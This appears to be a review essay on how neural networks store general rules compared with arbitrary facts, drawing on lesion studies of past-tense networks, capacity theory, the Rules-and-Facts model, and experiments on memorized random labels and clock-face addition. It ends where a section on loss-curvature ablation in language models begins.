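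This accounts for an apparent counterexample. Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that damage to a past-tense network hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, but she had trained it on some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Krauska and Feldman trained a more recent kind of network on three versions of a list of English verbs, in which irregular verbs made up about 5%, 26% or 95% of the examples. They then set between 5% and 100% of the weights to zero at random. Regular verbs held up better at every level of damage in the 5% version, and irregular verbs held up better at nearly every level in the 95% version. Changing only the training data therefore reversed the pattern of loss. The 26% version, the closest to real English, still mostly favoured regular verbs and didn't reproduce FCL's scores.

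Frequency can also produce a full double dissociation inside one network. When Bullinaria made irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Two patients with different amounts of the same damage would then appear to have opposite deficits. The effect requires a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but English tends towards such a balance because rarely used irregular verbs tend to become regular or drop out of the language.

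### Small networks and chance

Some early models produced double dissociations simply because they were tiny. Suppose three hidden units contribute 5, −4 and 1 to an output, which makes a total of 2. Removing the first leaves −3 and reverses the answer, while removing the second raises the total to 6. Bullinaria measures this by dividing a single contribution by the total:

$$C_j = \frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

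If $C_j$ is greater than 1, losing unit $j$ alone flips the sign of the total. Many contributions were that large in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in one with 100. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had found in 1995 that convincing double dissociations in small networks disappeared as they added hidden units, and the only difference left was that irregular items were more easily damaged. Avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. A language model's huge number of units doesn't guarantee that every item in it is safe from this effect, since one fact could still depend on a few large contributions.

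Chance can produce opposite deficits in larger networks too. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units on English plurals and past tenses. They then damaged 1,065 copies of it, removing a different random 3% of the connections from each. Some lesions badly hurt regular verbs and left irregular nouns almost untouched, while others did the opposite. Most lesions did neither. A neurologist who reports only the most striking patients would be selecting similar extremes.

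Part of the scatter comes from the small number of test items. The intact network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so each one it lost lowered its score by five percentage points. The hardest contrast to find was also the one that matters most for the past tense, in which regular verbs are badly hurt and irregular verbs are spared. *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology* (Plunkett and Bandelow, 2006) likewise concludes that double dissociations between regular and irregular forms should very rarely arise by chance, but that short tests make them more likely. Chance could therefore plausibly explain a few remarkable cases, but it is unlikely to explain a pattern that many patients share.

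### Telling fragility from location

The same problem comes up when researchers ablate part of a modern model and find that it has lost arbitrary facts but kept general rules. The ablation may have hit a place that holds the facts, or the facts may have been more fragile, so that any damage of that size would have removed them first. Researchers can't tell which happened from this result alone, whether they removed units or directions in weight space chosen by the curvature of the loss function.

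The most useful control is damage with no specific location. Researchers can add noise evenly to all the weights, or remove many random sets of the same size, until the model does as badly on unrelated text as it did after the targeted ablation. If the model still loses the facts first, their fragility explains at least part of the result, and only the extra loss from the targeted ablation is evidence about location. It helps to try several kinds of damage, because modellers have often assumed that they are equivalent. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) examine this assumption in two well-known models.

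Researchers can also compare facts and rule-based items that were equally secure before the damage, for example by matching their frequency in the training data and the model's confidence in the right answer. Matching confidence isn't enough on its own, because the same total can be more or less easily upset depending on what it is made up of. A total of 2 made up of 5, −4 and 1 is much easier to upset than one made up of twenty contributions of 0.1. This is another reason to include the noise test.

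A difference in location also predicts that some other ablation will do the reverse, harming the rules more than the facts. Researchers should look for this reversal in the same model and at several strengths of damage, since one that appears only when the amount of damage changes could be Bullinaria's crossing pattern. They should also test it on facts and rules that were not used to choose what to remove, because a lesion that hurts 20 particular facts by chance should have no special effect on 200 others. Even a reversal that passes these tests may reflect another difference that correlates with the one between facts and rules, as the difference between sound and meaning did in Joanisse and Seidenberg's network.

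Thomas, Purser and colleagues, in *Are imaging and lesioning convergent methods for assessing functional specialisation?*, studied a past-tense network with a direct route from input to output and an indirect one through 20 hidden units. Damaging the direct route hurt regular verbs more, while damaging the indirect route hurt irregular verbs more. But total activity in each route of the intact network did not show this division. The difference appeared only when they compared patterns of activity within the indirect route, which were more alike among regular verbs than between regular and irregular ones. Very heavy damage is also hard to interpret. They warn that as damage increases, the results increasingly reflect what the remaining units put out at rest, so items whose correct answer matches that resting output will seem to survive. It is therefore worth checking whether a damaged language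 model gives its "spared" answers to every question.

Failing to find a double dissociation doesn't prove that two things are stored together, either. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system with separate parts and argues that damaging the parts one at a time typically won't reveal how such a system is divided.

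## Why arbitrary facts use capacity that rules do not

Specifying a thousand people's birthdays takes about 8,500 bits, because each takes $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits and none helps to predict another. Ten thousand birthdays take about 85,000 bits, but the rule that adds -ed to a regular verb takes the same number of bits whether English has a hundred regular verbs or ten thousand.

The less likely a rule makes an exception, the more capacity a network needs to store it. If everything else the network has learned gives the right answer a probability $p$, storing that answer takes another $-\log_2 p$ bits. A network that has learned the -ed rule from other verbs might predict "jumped" with 99% confidence, so it needs only about 0.01 more bits to store that form. An irregular form to which the rule gives a probability of one in a thousand needs about 10 bits, slightly more than the 8.5 bits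 needed to store a person's birthday as a day of the year.

### Bits per parameter

To convert bits into network size, we need to know how many bits a parameter can hold (a network's parameters are its weights and a few other trained numbers). In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The first five details were random and, together with the person's pronoun, came to nearly 48 bits per person. The working city was always where the employer had its headquarters. A model that has learned where each of the 263 employers is based therefore needs no further bits for anyone's working city, however many people there are.

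Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits the model must contain. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. The figure of 2 held across model sizes and shapes.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits, and each string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how many bits the trained model's predictions save when encoding the training strings. The total saving grew with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

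A thousand birthdays would thus use the capacity of about 4,300 parameters at the first rate and 2,400 at the second, or 8,500 if each birthday had appeared only 100 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's rate is for facts that appear in many wordings and that the model can later use to answer questions, while Morris and colleagues' is for exact strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower rate, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for its own family of small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata in 100 passes would take about a trillion parameters.

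These rates are averages, so they don't mean that each birthday has four weights to itself. If anything, such dense storage makes it less likely that a fact has its own weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models lost no knowledge when they rounded each weight to 8 bits, so the models held 2 bits of knowledge in every 8 bits of storage. They infer that the knowledge must be packed compactly across all the layers, but they base this on the density rather than on finding where individual facts are stored.

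Other material in the training data can also reduce how many facts a model stores. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the amount stored fell by a factor of only 1.3.

Real text contains patterns as well as arbitrary details, so Morris and colleagues count as memorized only the bits that a reference model with general knowledge of the language couldn't have supplied. The correct answer to a sum may add nothing to this count, because the reference model can supply it too. In their experiments, models started to improve on new text only when the training set held more information than they could store. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples. More data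 usually helps a model generalize anyway, so the evidence for this explanation is mainly that the improvement began at about the predicted training set size.

### Gardner's limit

For the simplest network, one can calculate the capacity exactly. It has $d$ inputs, one weight for each, and answers "yes" or "no" according to the sign of the weighted sum. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the $2^n$ ways of labelling $n$ inputs such a network can reproduce. Unless the inputs have some special arrangement, the number is

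$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k},$$

which is exactly half of all labellings when $n = 2d$. In a large network the change around this point is abrupt. With 1,000 weights, all but about one in a million random labellings of 1,800 inputs are within reach, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 inputs. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 by calculating how the range of weights that fit every label shrinks as one adds more labels. A random yes-or-no label is one bit, so the limit is 2 bits per weight.

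This limit does not apply to labels that follow a rule the network can express. If some setting of the 1,000 weights produced the labels, that setting fits a million inputs as well as it fits ten.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné and colleagues combine the two cases in one training set. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. A "teacher" with fixed weights $w_\star$, which the learner never sees, supplies most of the labels, and coin flips supply the rest:

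$$y = \begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}\!\left(w_\star\cdot x/\sqrt d\right) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{(rule)}\\[2pt] +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \quad\text{(fact)}\end{cases}$$

The learner receives $n$ labelled examples and doesn't know which are facts. The theory applies when $n$ and $d$ are very large and their ratio $\alpha = n/d$ is fixed. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the task is pure rule learning, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ it is Gardner's problem.

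The rule error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the teacher, and the fact error is the share of coin-flip examples in the training set that it gets wrong. Guessing gives 50% on both. The learner cannot distinguish the facts from labeling mistakes. Most earlier theoretical work treated them as mistakes and covered only the rule error, but here memorizing the facts is half of the task.

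These randomly labeled facts are closer to irregular past tenses like "went" than to birthdays, because the teacher's rule gives an answer for every input and about half of the random labels contradict it.

A single-layer learner can still fit every label in such a mixture if there aren't too many examples. With a common training loss, the hinge loss, the largest $\alpha$ at which it can do so satisfies

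$$1=\alpha\left[\frac12-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\alpha(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi}\right].$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ this gives Gardner's value of 2 examples per weight. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it gives about 3.8, of which only 0.38 are facts. So the network can hold far fewer facts when it also has to fit a rule. The rule's examples need no storage of their own, but they reduce the weight settings available for fitting the facts.

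### Why a linear learner has to compromise

Fitting the facts also makes the learner worse at the rule. In a single-layer learner, the rule error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees. A learner with exactly the teacher's weights has a rule error of zero but gets half the facts wrong, because the facts' labels are coin flips unrelated to the teacher. To get more of them right, it has to turn its weights away from the teacher's, which increases its rule error.

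The balance depends on $\lambda$, the strength of a penalty on large weights, much like the weight decay in the reading networks. With $\lambda$ near zero, the learner fits the training labels as closely as it can. A moderate $\lambda$ gives the lowest rule error, but the learner then gets more facts wrong, and no value of $\lambda$ makes both errors low.

### How a wider network holds both

Farné and colleagues then add a hidden layer with fixed random weights, so that training changes only the weights from the hidden layer to the output. With a very large number of hidden units, such a network works by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up the results:

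$$f(x)=\sum_{\nu} c_\nu\,K(\rho_\nu).$$

Here $\rho_\nu$ is the similarity between $x$ and training example $\nu$. It is 1 if the two are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Training sets the coefficients $c_\nu$. The function $K$, called the kernel, depends on how the hidden units respond to their input.

In a space with very many dimensions, two random inputs are almost always nearly unrelated. So $\rho$ is close to 0 for every training example, unless $x$ is itself one of them, in which case $\rho = 1$ for that example. Only the kernel's behavior at these two points matters, and two numbers describe it:

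$$\mu_1^2=K'(0),\qquad \mu_\star^2=K(1)-K(0)-K'(0).$$

The first number is the kernel's slope at 0. Near 0 the kernel is almost linear, and a sum of linear comparisons is a weighted sum of the input's entries, which is what a single-layer network computes. This part can learn the teacher's rule. The second number is the kernel's height above that line at $\rho = 1$. The extra height matters only when the network sees a training example again. It lets training add $c_\nu\mu_\star^2$ to the output for example $\nu$, enough to fit a label that contradicts the rule, while barely changing the output for new inputs. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the same effect as a local distortion.

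A linear learner has $\mu_\star^2 = 0$, so it cannot make corrections this way. Of the other two learners in the table, one uses hidden units with an S-shaped response (erf) and the other uses units that turn negative totals into zero (ReLU). One tenth of the labels are facts, and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension. The learners minimize squared error, and the percentages follow from Farné and colleagues' formulas.

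| Learner | $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ | Fact error at the $\lambda$ best for the rule | Rule error with $\lambda$ near 0 | Fact error with $\lambda$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| erf | 0.09 | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 1.3% | 21.2% | 0% |

At its best $\lambda$, each of the three learners has a rule error of 20.8%. The lowest rule error any method could reach with these data is 20.1%. But at those values of $\lambda$, the linear learner gets about a quarter of the facts wrong, and the ReLU learner about one in eighty. The ReLU learner can get every fact right if its rule error rises by 0.4 percentage points.

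With the right kernel, that small cost disappears too. This happens when

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1,$$

which is 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 5.3 when half of them are. Above this ratio, the learner relies too much on corrections for single examples, even for examples that follow the rule, and the rule error goes up. The result is exact for squared error. With the hinge loss, no kernel reaches the lowest rule error and zero fact error at the same setting.

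Facts stored this way still take up capacity, because a finite-width network can store all of them only if it is wide enough for the size of the training set. An infinitely wide network can store any number of facts.

### Different parts of the function, the same weights

The theory shows that a network can store a rule and a set of arbitrary labels in different components of the function it computes, with the rule in a component that changes smoothly with the input and applies everywhere, and the labels in one that affects the output only at the training examples.

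Both components come from the same trained output weights, though, so they don't differ in location. All hidden units have the same response curve, whose straight part gives $\mu_1$ and whose bent part gives $\mu_\star$. Every unit therefore contributes to both components, and an experimenter could not delete the facts and spare the rule by removing a group of units. We also can't learn from this model whether training would sort rules and facts into different units or layers, because the weights into its only hidden layer are random and never change. Farné and colleagues leave open whether memorization is localized in particular parts of larger networks, such as attention heads.

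### The same task with photographs

To find out what changes when the hidden layers also learn, Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1. Automobiles with random labels were the facts. The training set contained 6,144 images, including 1,228 automobiles.

They trained a two-layer network and a four-layer network, each with about 2.7 million trainable weights. They then froze everything except the output weights and recomputed those for a wide range of $\lambda$. They did the same with the two-layer network's random starting weights. With random hidden weights, the network misclassified a substantial share of the automobiles at the value of $\lambda$ that was best for telling new cats from dogs. Training the two-layer network improved both scores but didn't remove the trade-off between them.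 The trained four-layer network classified every automobile correctly at the value that was best for cats and dogs.

The four-layer network has only 432 hidden units feeding its output, which by Gardner's limit is enough for about 860 random labels, and there were 1,228 automobiles in addition to the cats and dogs. The output weights alone can't have stored the labels, so the earlier layers must have learned to arrange the automobiles partly according to their random labels. Consistent with this, the same network with untrained hidden layers could not fit the random labels even with $\lambda$ at zero.

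The photographs make the task easier in one respect. An automobile looks nothing like a cat or a dog, so its label doesn't contradict the rule the way "went" contradicts -ed. This can't fully explain the four-layer network's success, since the network with random hidden weights was given the same images. Farné and colleagues also caution that the experiment doesn't show that depth was responsible.

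### Why the rule usually comes first

Networks also learn rules and facts at different times. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analyze this timing for deep linear networks. These networks have two or more layers of weights, and each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. They can compute only what a single layer can, but they learn differently.

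Their method splits the training data into independent patterns, each linking a group of inputs to a group of outputs. A pattern's strength $s$ is larger the more items share it and the more consistently they do. During training, the network's version of the pattern, $a$, grows from a tiny starting value towards $s$. With two layers and with one, the growth follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)\quad\text{(two layers)},\qquad \tau\frac{da}{dt}=s-a\quad\text{(one layer)},$$

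where $\tau$ is a unit of time that depends on the size of the training steps. With two layers, each layer's weights change in proportion to the other's, which is where the factor $a$ comes from. A pattern starts slowly and speeds up as it grows, and strong patterns speed up much sooner. Starting from $a_0$, a pattern is half learned at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right).$$

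Suppose the data describe 99 birds. All have feathers, and each has one feature that no other bird has. The pattern common to all the birds has strength 10, and the 98 patterns that distinguish individual birds have strength 1 each. If every pattern starts at 0.001, the network has half learned the common one at $0.46\tau$ and the others at $3.45\tau$. A single-layer network has half learned all of them at the same time, $0.69\tau$. The order therefore depends on having more than one layer as well as on the data.

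Arbitrary labels are slow to learn even if they carry as much signal overall as a rule does. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, compare structured data with random data of the same variance. If a single pattern of strength 10 links 100 inputs to 50 outputs, replacing the outputs with random numbers of the same variance produces 50 patterns, with strengths from about 0.4 to 2.4. From the same starting value as before, the strongest is half learned at $1.6\tau$ and the weakest at $7.3\tau$. This is consistent with experiments on image classifiers, which usually take longer to learn planted random labels than correct ones.

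A network learns the shared pattern first, so for a while it applies the pattern too widely. In one example from Saxe and colleagues, a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, so its output for "salmon can fly" rises before it falls again. Children who say "goed" make a similar mistake, though the theory doesn't explain why many of them said "went" correctly at first.

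When several routes through a network could do the same job, shared routes also have the advantage of learning faster. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyze a network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through a common middle layer. They trained each kind of input with only four kinds of output. The middle weights learned faster because they were used in all 28 trained combinations, while each set of input weights was used in only four. The trained network also handled the 21 combinations left out of training.

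Lampinen and Ganguli found that networks with nonlinear units start to fit random noise earlier than their theory of linear networks predicts. They suspect that a nonlinear network can fit the noise using strong patterns it has already learned, which a linear network can't do. If they are right, facts learned late may still depend on the same weights as the rules learned before them.

In some tasks the order is reversed, and a network fits all its training examples long before it finds the rule. Researchers call this grokking, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats it as a competition between the time it takes to memorize and the time it takes to generalize. A standard example is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Neither number alone gives any information about the answer, so the data lack the kind of strong pattern that a deep linear network learns first.

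## Experiments that plant arbitrary labels in a network

To find out where a network stores arbitrary facts, researchers need to know which of its answers come from memory alone. They can rarely tell this from real data, because an item that looks arbitrary may follow from a pattern nobody has noticed. So they replace some of the labels in a collection of photographs with random ones, and train a network until it reproduces every label, right or wrong. If the network then answers "truck" for a photograph of a cat that was randomly labelled "truck", it must have memorized that photograph.

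Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary image networks can fit a training set even when all its labels are random. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) used random data to study how such networks memorize. Most later experiments randomize only some of the labels. A planted label then usually contradicts a rule that the network can learn from the other examples, as in the Rules-and-Facts model, so the results are mainly about exceptions to rules rather than facts like birthdays.

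Jiang and colleagues compare images with English verbs, and their score for how regular an image is places planted labels on the psychologists' scale. Mislabelled images tend to score lowest, with rare but correctly labelled ones just above them. Networks did worse than chance on some of the lowest-scoring images when they hadn't trained on them, even with 90% of the data to learn from. Jiang and colleagues liken this to children saying "goed". They also gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 photographs and recorded how soon the network fitted each photograph. More than 95% of the quarter it fitted most slowly had random labels.

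### Memorizing makes a network fragile

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared networks trained on correct labels with networks of the same design trained on shuffled ones. They used one design each for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the much larger photograph collection ImageNet. They switched off units in random order and measured each network's accuracy on its training examples. All the networks started close to 100%, but those with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster. The digit and CIFAR-10 networks showed the same difference when the researchers added random noise to every unit. Because this noise affected the whole network rather than particular units, the result is evidence that small disturbances break arbitrary facts more easily.

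Their explanation is that memorizing a large training set takes up more of a network's capacity than learning the set's structure, so random damage is more likely to hit something the network needs. Consistent with this, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training on random labels produced weights of higher rank, which means that they use more independent directions. This result is compatible with the idea that an arbitrary fact takes up few directions, because both studies looked at whole training sets. Thousands of unrelated labels can together take up many directions even if each one takes up few.

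The effect also appears with correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did worst on new images were more fragile than the five that did best. All of these comparisons are between networks, so we can't tell from them whether the memorized items inside one network would fail before the rest.

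### The disagreement over layers

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues concluded in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) that networks memorize mostly in their last layers. Their main example is VGG-16, a standard image network, which they trained on photographs in 100 classes with some labels shuffled. At each layer they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes, grouping the shuffled images once by their random labels and once by their true ones.

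Early in training, the network put many of the images with shuffled labels in their true class, although its training data never included their true labels. By the end, the early layers still grouped these images by true class, but the last few layers had regrouped them by random label. The researchers then "rewound" single layers by resetting each layer's weights to their values at an earlier point in training. Rewinding just the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters across the whole image) restored accuracy on new images to over 90% of its best value.

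Being able to read an item from a layer doesn't prove that the network stores it there, so such readings alone can't show that early layers store rules and late layers store facts. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on ImageNet with its correct labels and also gave each image an extra random label. They trained small classifiers attached to the layers to predict the random labels, without letting this training affect the network itself. The classifiers got almost none right after the first layer and about 70% right at the end of the network. Because the random labels never changed the network's weights, its later layers must have made individual training images easier to tell apart.

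The rewinding result has another explanation. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the layer outputs of a memorizing network still contain enough information to predict true labels, without any change to its weights. If the rule survives inside the network, rewinding a late layer may only let the rule affect the output again, which wouldn't mean the planted labels were stored entirely in that layer.

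In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) mislabelled 10% of the images and trained two sizes of ResNet, a common image network, and a vision transformer. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on accuracy on the mislabelled images. The layers that did affect it varied between networks, and they also affected accuracy on correctly labelled images. During training, the mislabelled images pushed on the weights about as hard as all the correctly labelled images combined, and in nearly the opposite direction. This was true to a similar degree throughout the network.

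They also reset one layer of the smaller ResNet to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most choices of layer, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the new weights had not been trained on those images, so the other layers must have contained enough information to determine the labels. Resetting a layer may therefore fail to delete what a network has memorized, because ordinary training on other examples can bring it back.

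The two studies differ in network design, number of classes and length of training, and nobody has shown which difference matters. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) applied four methods of locating memorized items to 12 language classification tasks, and found that memorization happens gradually across layers and that its location depends on the task. So some networks may store arbitrary items in late layers, but there is little support for this as a general rule.

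### How many neurons hold one label

Maini and colleagues next looked at individual units, which in convolutional layers meant the output of a whole filter. For a given image, they removed the unit whose loss would most harm the network's answer for that image and least harm its answers for others. They repeated this until the network changed its answer for the image. On average, they had to remove 5.1 units for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The units came from several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image.

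The researchers conclude that each memorized example depends on a small number of neurons spread over the network. This would support the view that an arbitrary fact takes up fewer units than a general rule. But the number could also be small because the memorized label is easily disrupted. If a cat is labelled "truck", training on all the ordinary cats pushes the network towards answering "cat", so "truck" may score only slightly higher.

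Removing the units for a mislabelled image also did less harm to the network's other answers, which suggests that arbitrary items share less with the rest of what the network has learned. But the researchers removed only about a third as many units for a mislabelled image as for a correctly labelled one. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of units, or compare images on which the network's answer was equally secure.

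A network can keep planted labels in separate units if its training forces it to. Maini and colleagues reserved some units for individual images, switched each of these on only when its image came up in training, and left the other units on for every image. When they switched off the reserved units after training, accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the images the network then misclassified were ambiguous or unusual. The experiment doesn't show whether networks separate planted labels this way in ordinary training.

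### Wrong sums on a clock face

Nobody knows exactly what rule a network has learned from photographs. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, avoided this problem by using addition on a clock face with 97 numbers. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on half of all possible sums and gave 35% of those sums random answers. The network memorized the planted answers and still got nearly all new sums right.

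The rule takes a known form in this network. Going through the numbers from 0 to 96, the weights of a unit that serves the rule rise and fall like a wave. When the network adds $m$ and $n$, the waves combine so that its output for a possible answer $q$ is approximately

$$f_q(m,n)\approx\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{97}\,\sigma_k\,(m+n-q)\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of units and $\sigma_k$ is the number of full waves that unit $k$ fits into the 97 numbers. If $q$ is the right answer, $m+n-q$ is 0 or 97, every cosine equals 1, and so does the output. For a wrong answer the waves are out of step and largely cancel.

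The trained network had two groups of units, one with wave-like weights and one with irregular weights. When the researchers removed irregular units first, accuracy on the planted answers fell and accuracy on new sums stayed high. When they removed wave-like units first, the reverse happened. If the planted answers had merely been more fragile, they should have failed first both times. The researchers also chose the units by the shape of their weights, not by testing which removals had the desired effect. This is strong evidence that a network can store a rule and arbitrary labels in different units of the same layer.

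In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks to add numbers on a clock face with 113 numbers, and assigned wrong answers to as many as 80% of the training sums. With that many wrong answers, the networks appeared not to have learned addition at all. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. The part they deleted, tested on its own, mainly reproduced the wrong answers. Removing whole units helped much less, even when Liu and Lu started with the units that seemed to contribute least to the rule.

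In those networks, many units carried parts of both the rule and the memorized answers, and the two were easier to separate by direction in weight space than by unit. Liu and Lu could find the right directions only because they knew what the rule looked like. The separation also wasn't exact, since the two parts don't add up to the original network. Removing units worked better when fewer answers were wrong, which may be why it worked so well for Doshi and colleagues.

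### Memorized answers that build on the rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found even closer sharing in small transformers. They trained one on sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model at first gave the correct answers even for those 5%, and learned the planted wrong answers only later.

The correct answers were still present inside the network after that. The researchers translated the activity at each layer into the first digit the network would have given if it had stopped there. At one middle layer, this was the correct digit for about half of the planted sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. By the final layer, it was the correct digit for almost none of them and the memorized digit for almost all. The network was apparently still working out the sum before it gave the memorized answer.

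For example, the network had learned that 3536 + 4028 is 6108 instead of 7564. One unit normally responds strongly to sums in certain ranges, including 7,000 to 9,000. When the network memorized the wrong answer, this unit's activity for 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its general pattern of response to other sums hardly changed. When the researchers replaced the activity in one of the higher layers with its values from before memorization, the network no longer gave many of the planted answers but still got new sums right. The planted answers depended on small adjustments to units that the network also used for the rule, rather than on separate units.

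Their other task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question, the network has to work out who the mentor is, but a memorized wrong answer doesn't require this step. Erasing the mentor's identity from the network's activity still made the memorized answers less likely, though it harmed correct answers to new questions more. Removing memorized items could therefore damage general abilities if it disrupted steps that both rely on.

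These results conflict with those of Doshi and colleagues, whose network kept its planted answers after losing many of the units for the rule. The tasks, network designs and share of wrong answers all differ, so the conflict may only mean that a network can memorize in more than one way. In both cases the rule survived the removal of something specific to the planted answers, which was a set of units in one network and a pattern of small changes across shared units in the other.

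### Arbitrary items are not learned independently

Even when no label predicts another, networks learn arbitrary items faster when there are more of them. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, with random labels, and with random labels on images made of random pixels. They counted how many times a network had to go through its training set to get 95% of it right. For a set of $n$ images, the number of passes was close to

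$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}.$$

With random labels, $a$ was 34.7 and $b$ was about 75,000. A network therefore needed about 59 passes through 3,125 images but only about 36 passes through 50,000. Attri and Guth conclude that the network doesn't memorize the items independently. Images made of random pixels have no edges or objects in common, so shared visual features can't explain the effect.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the items share storage. Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of image presentations, $an+b$. The constant $b$ is about 75,000 presentations, which a larger training set spreads over more images. It was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, so it could be the number needed to get training started from random weights, whatever the network is learning. Attri and Guth haven't identified the cause. When they raised the batch size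 (the number of images per weight update) and the learning rate along with the size of the training set, the benefit for random pixels disappeared in the larger sets.

They also found that networks trained on the same random labels from different starting weights gave different answers for new images, so the planted labels alone don't determine how a network classifies them. They would if, for example, every network gave a new image the label of the most similar training image.

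### Weight decay and spare capacity

How much a network memorizes also depends on its training. When Doshi and colleagues added enough weight decay, their network answered all new sums correctly but matched only about 65% of its training labels, because it gave the true answers to the sums with planted errors. The irregular units had almost disappeared, and most units had become wave-like. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output, left the irregular units in place but shrank their outputs. In other kinds of network, including a transformer, only weight decay reliably stopped the memorizing.

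Weight decay works against arbitrary labels because the weights that store such a label reduce the loss on only one example, while the weights that store a rule reduce it on thousands. Becker and colleagues likewise found that weight decay and dropout made it harder to read random labels from an image network. Training on altered copies of each image, such as cropped or mirrored ones, can also protect the rule. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained this way fit completely random labels and still learn features useful for other tasks.

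Spare capacity makes it possible to store a rule and arbitrary labels in separate units. Doshi and colleagues' network had 145,500 weights for about 1,650 planted answers, or some 11,000 bits, which is about 13 weights per bit. Liu and Lu found that in sufficiently wide networks, the units that worked best for the rule didn't overlap with a set of units large enough to reproduce the planted answers. But removing the other units recovered only part of the rule, so a wide network doesn't necessarily store the two separately. Stronger weight decay increased the width a network needed to fit all its labels.

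A language model trained on more facts than it can store has much less spare capacity than these networks, so it may have to use more of its units for both facts and rules.

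## Recitation, factual recall and reasoning in a language model's weights

A language model memorizes arbitrary material even when no one deliberately plants it in the training data. Given the opening words of a software licence or a famous speech, it may continue word for word. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from a four-word prompt. Such recitation is close to pure memory. The model can also state a fact in new words, add two numbers or draw a conclusion from a passage in the prompt, but it is less obvious how much these abilities rely on memory.

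In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire compared recitation, factual recall and reasoning by deleting part of a model's weights and measuring how much of each ability was left. They used the curvature of the loss to choose what to delete.

### What curvature measures

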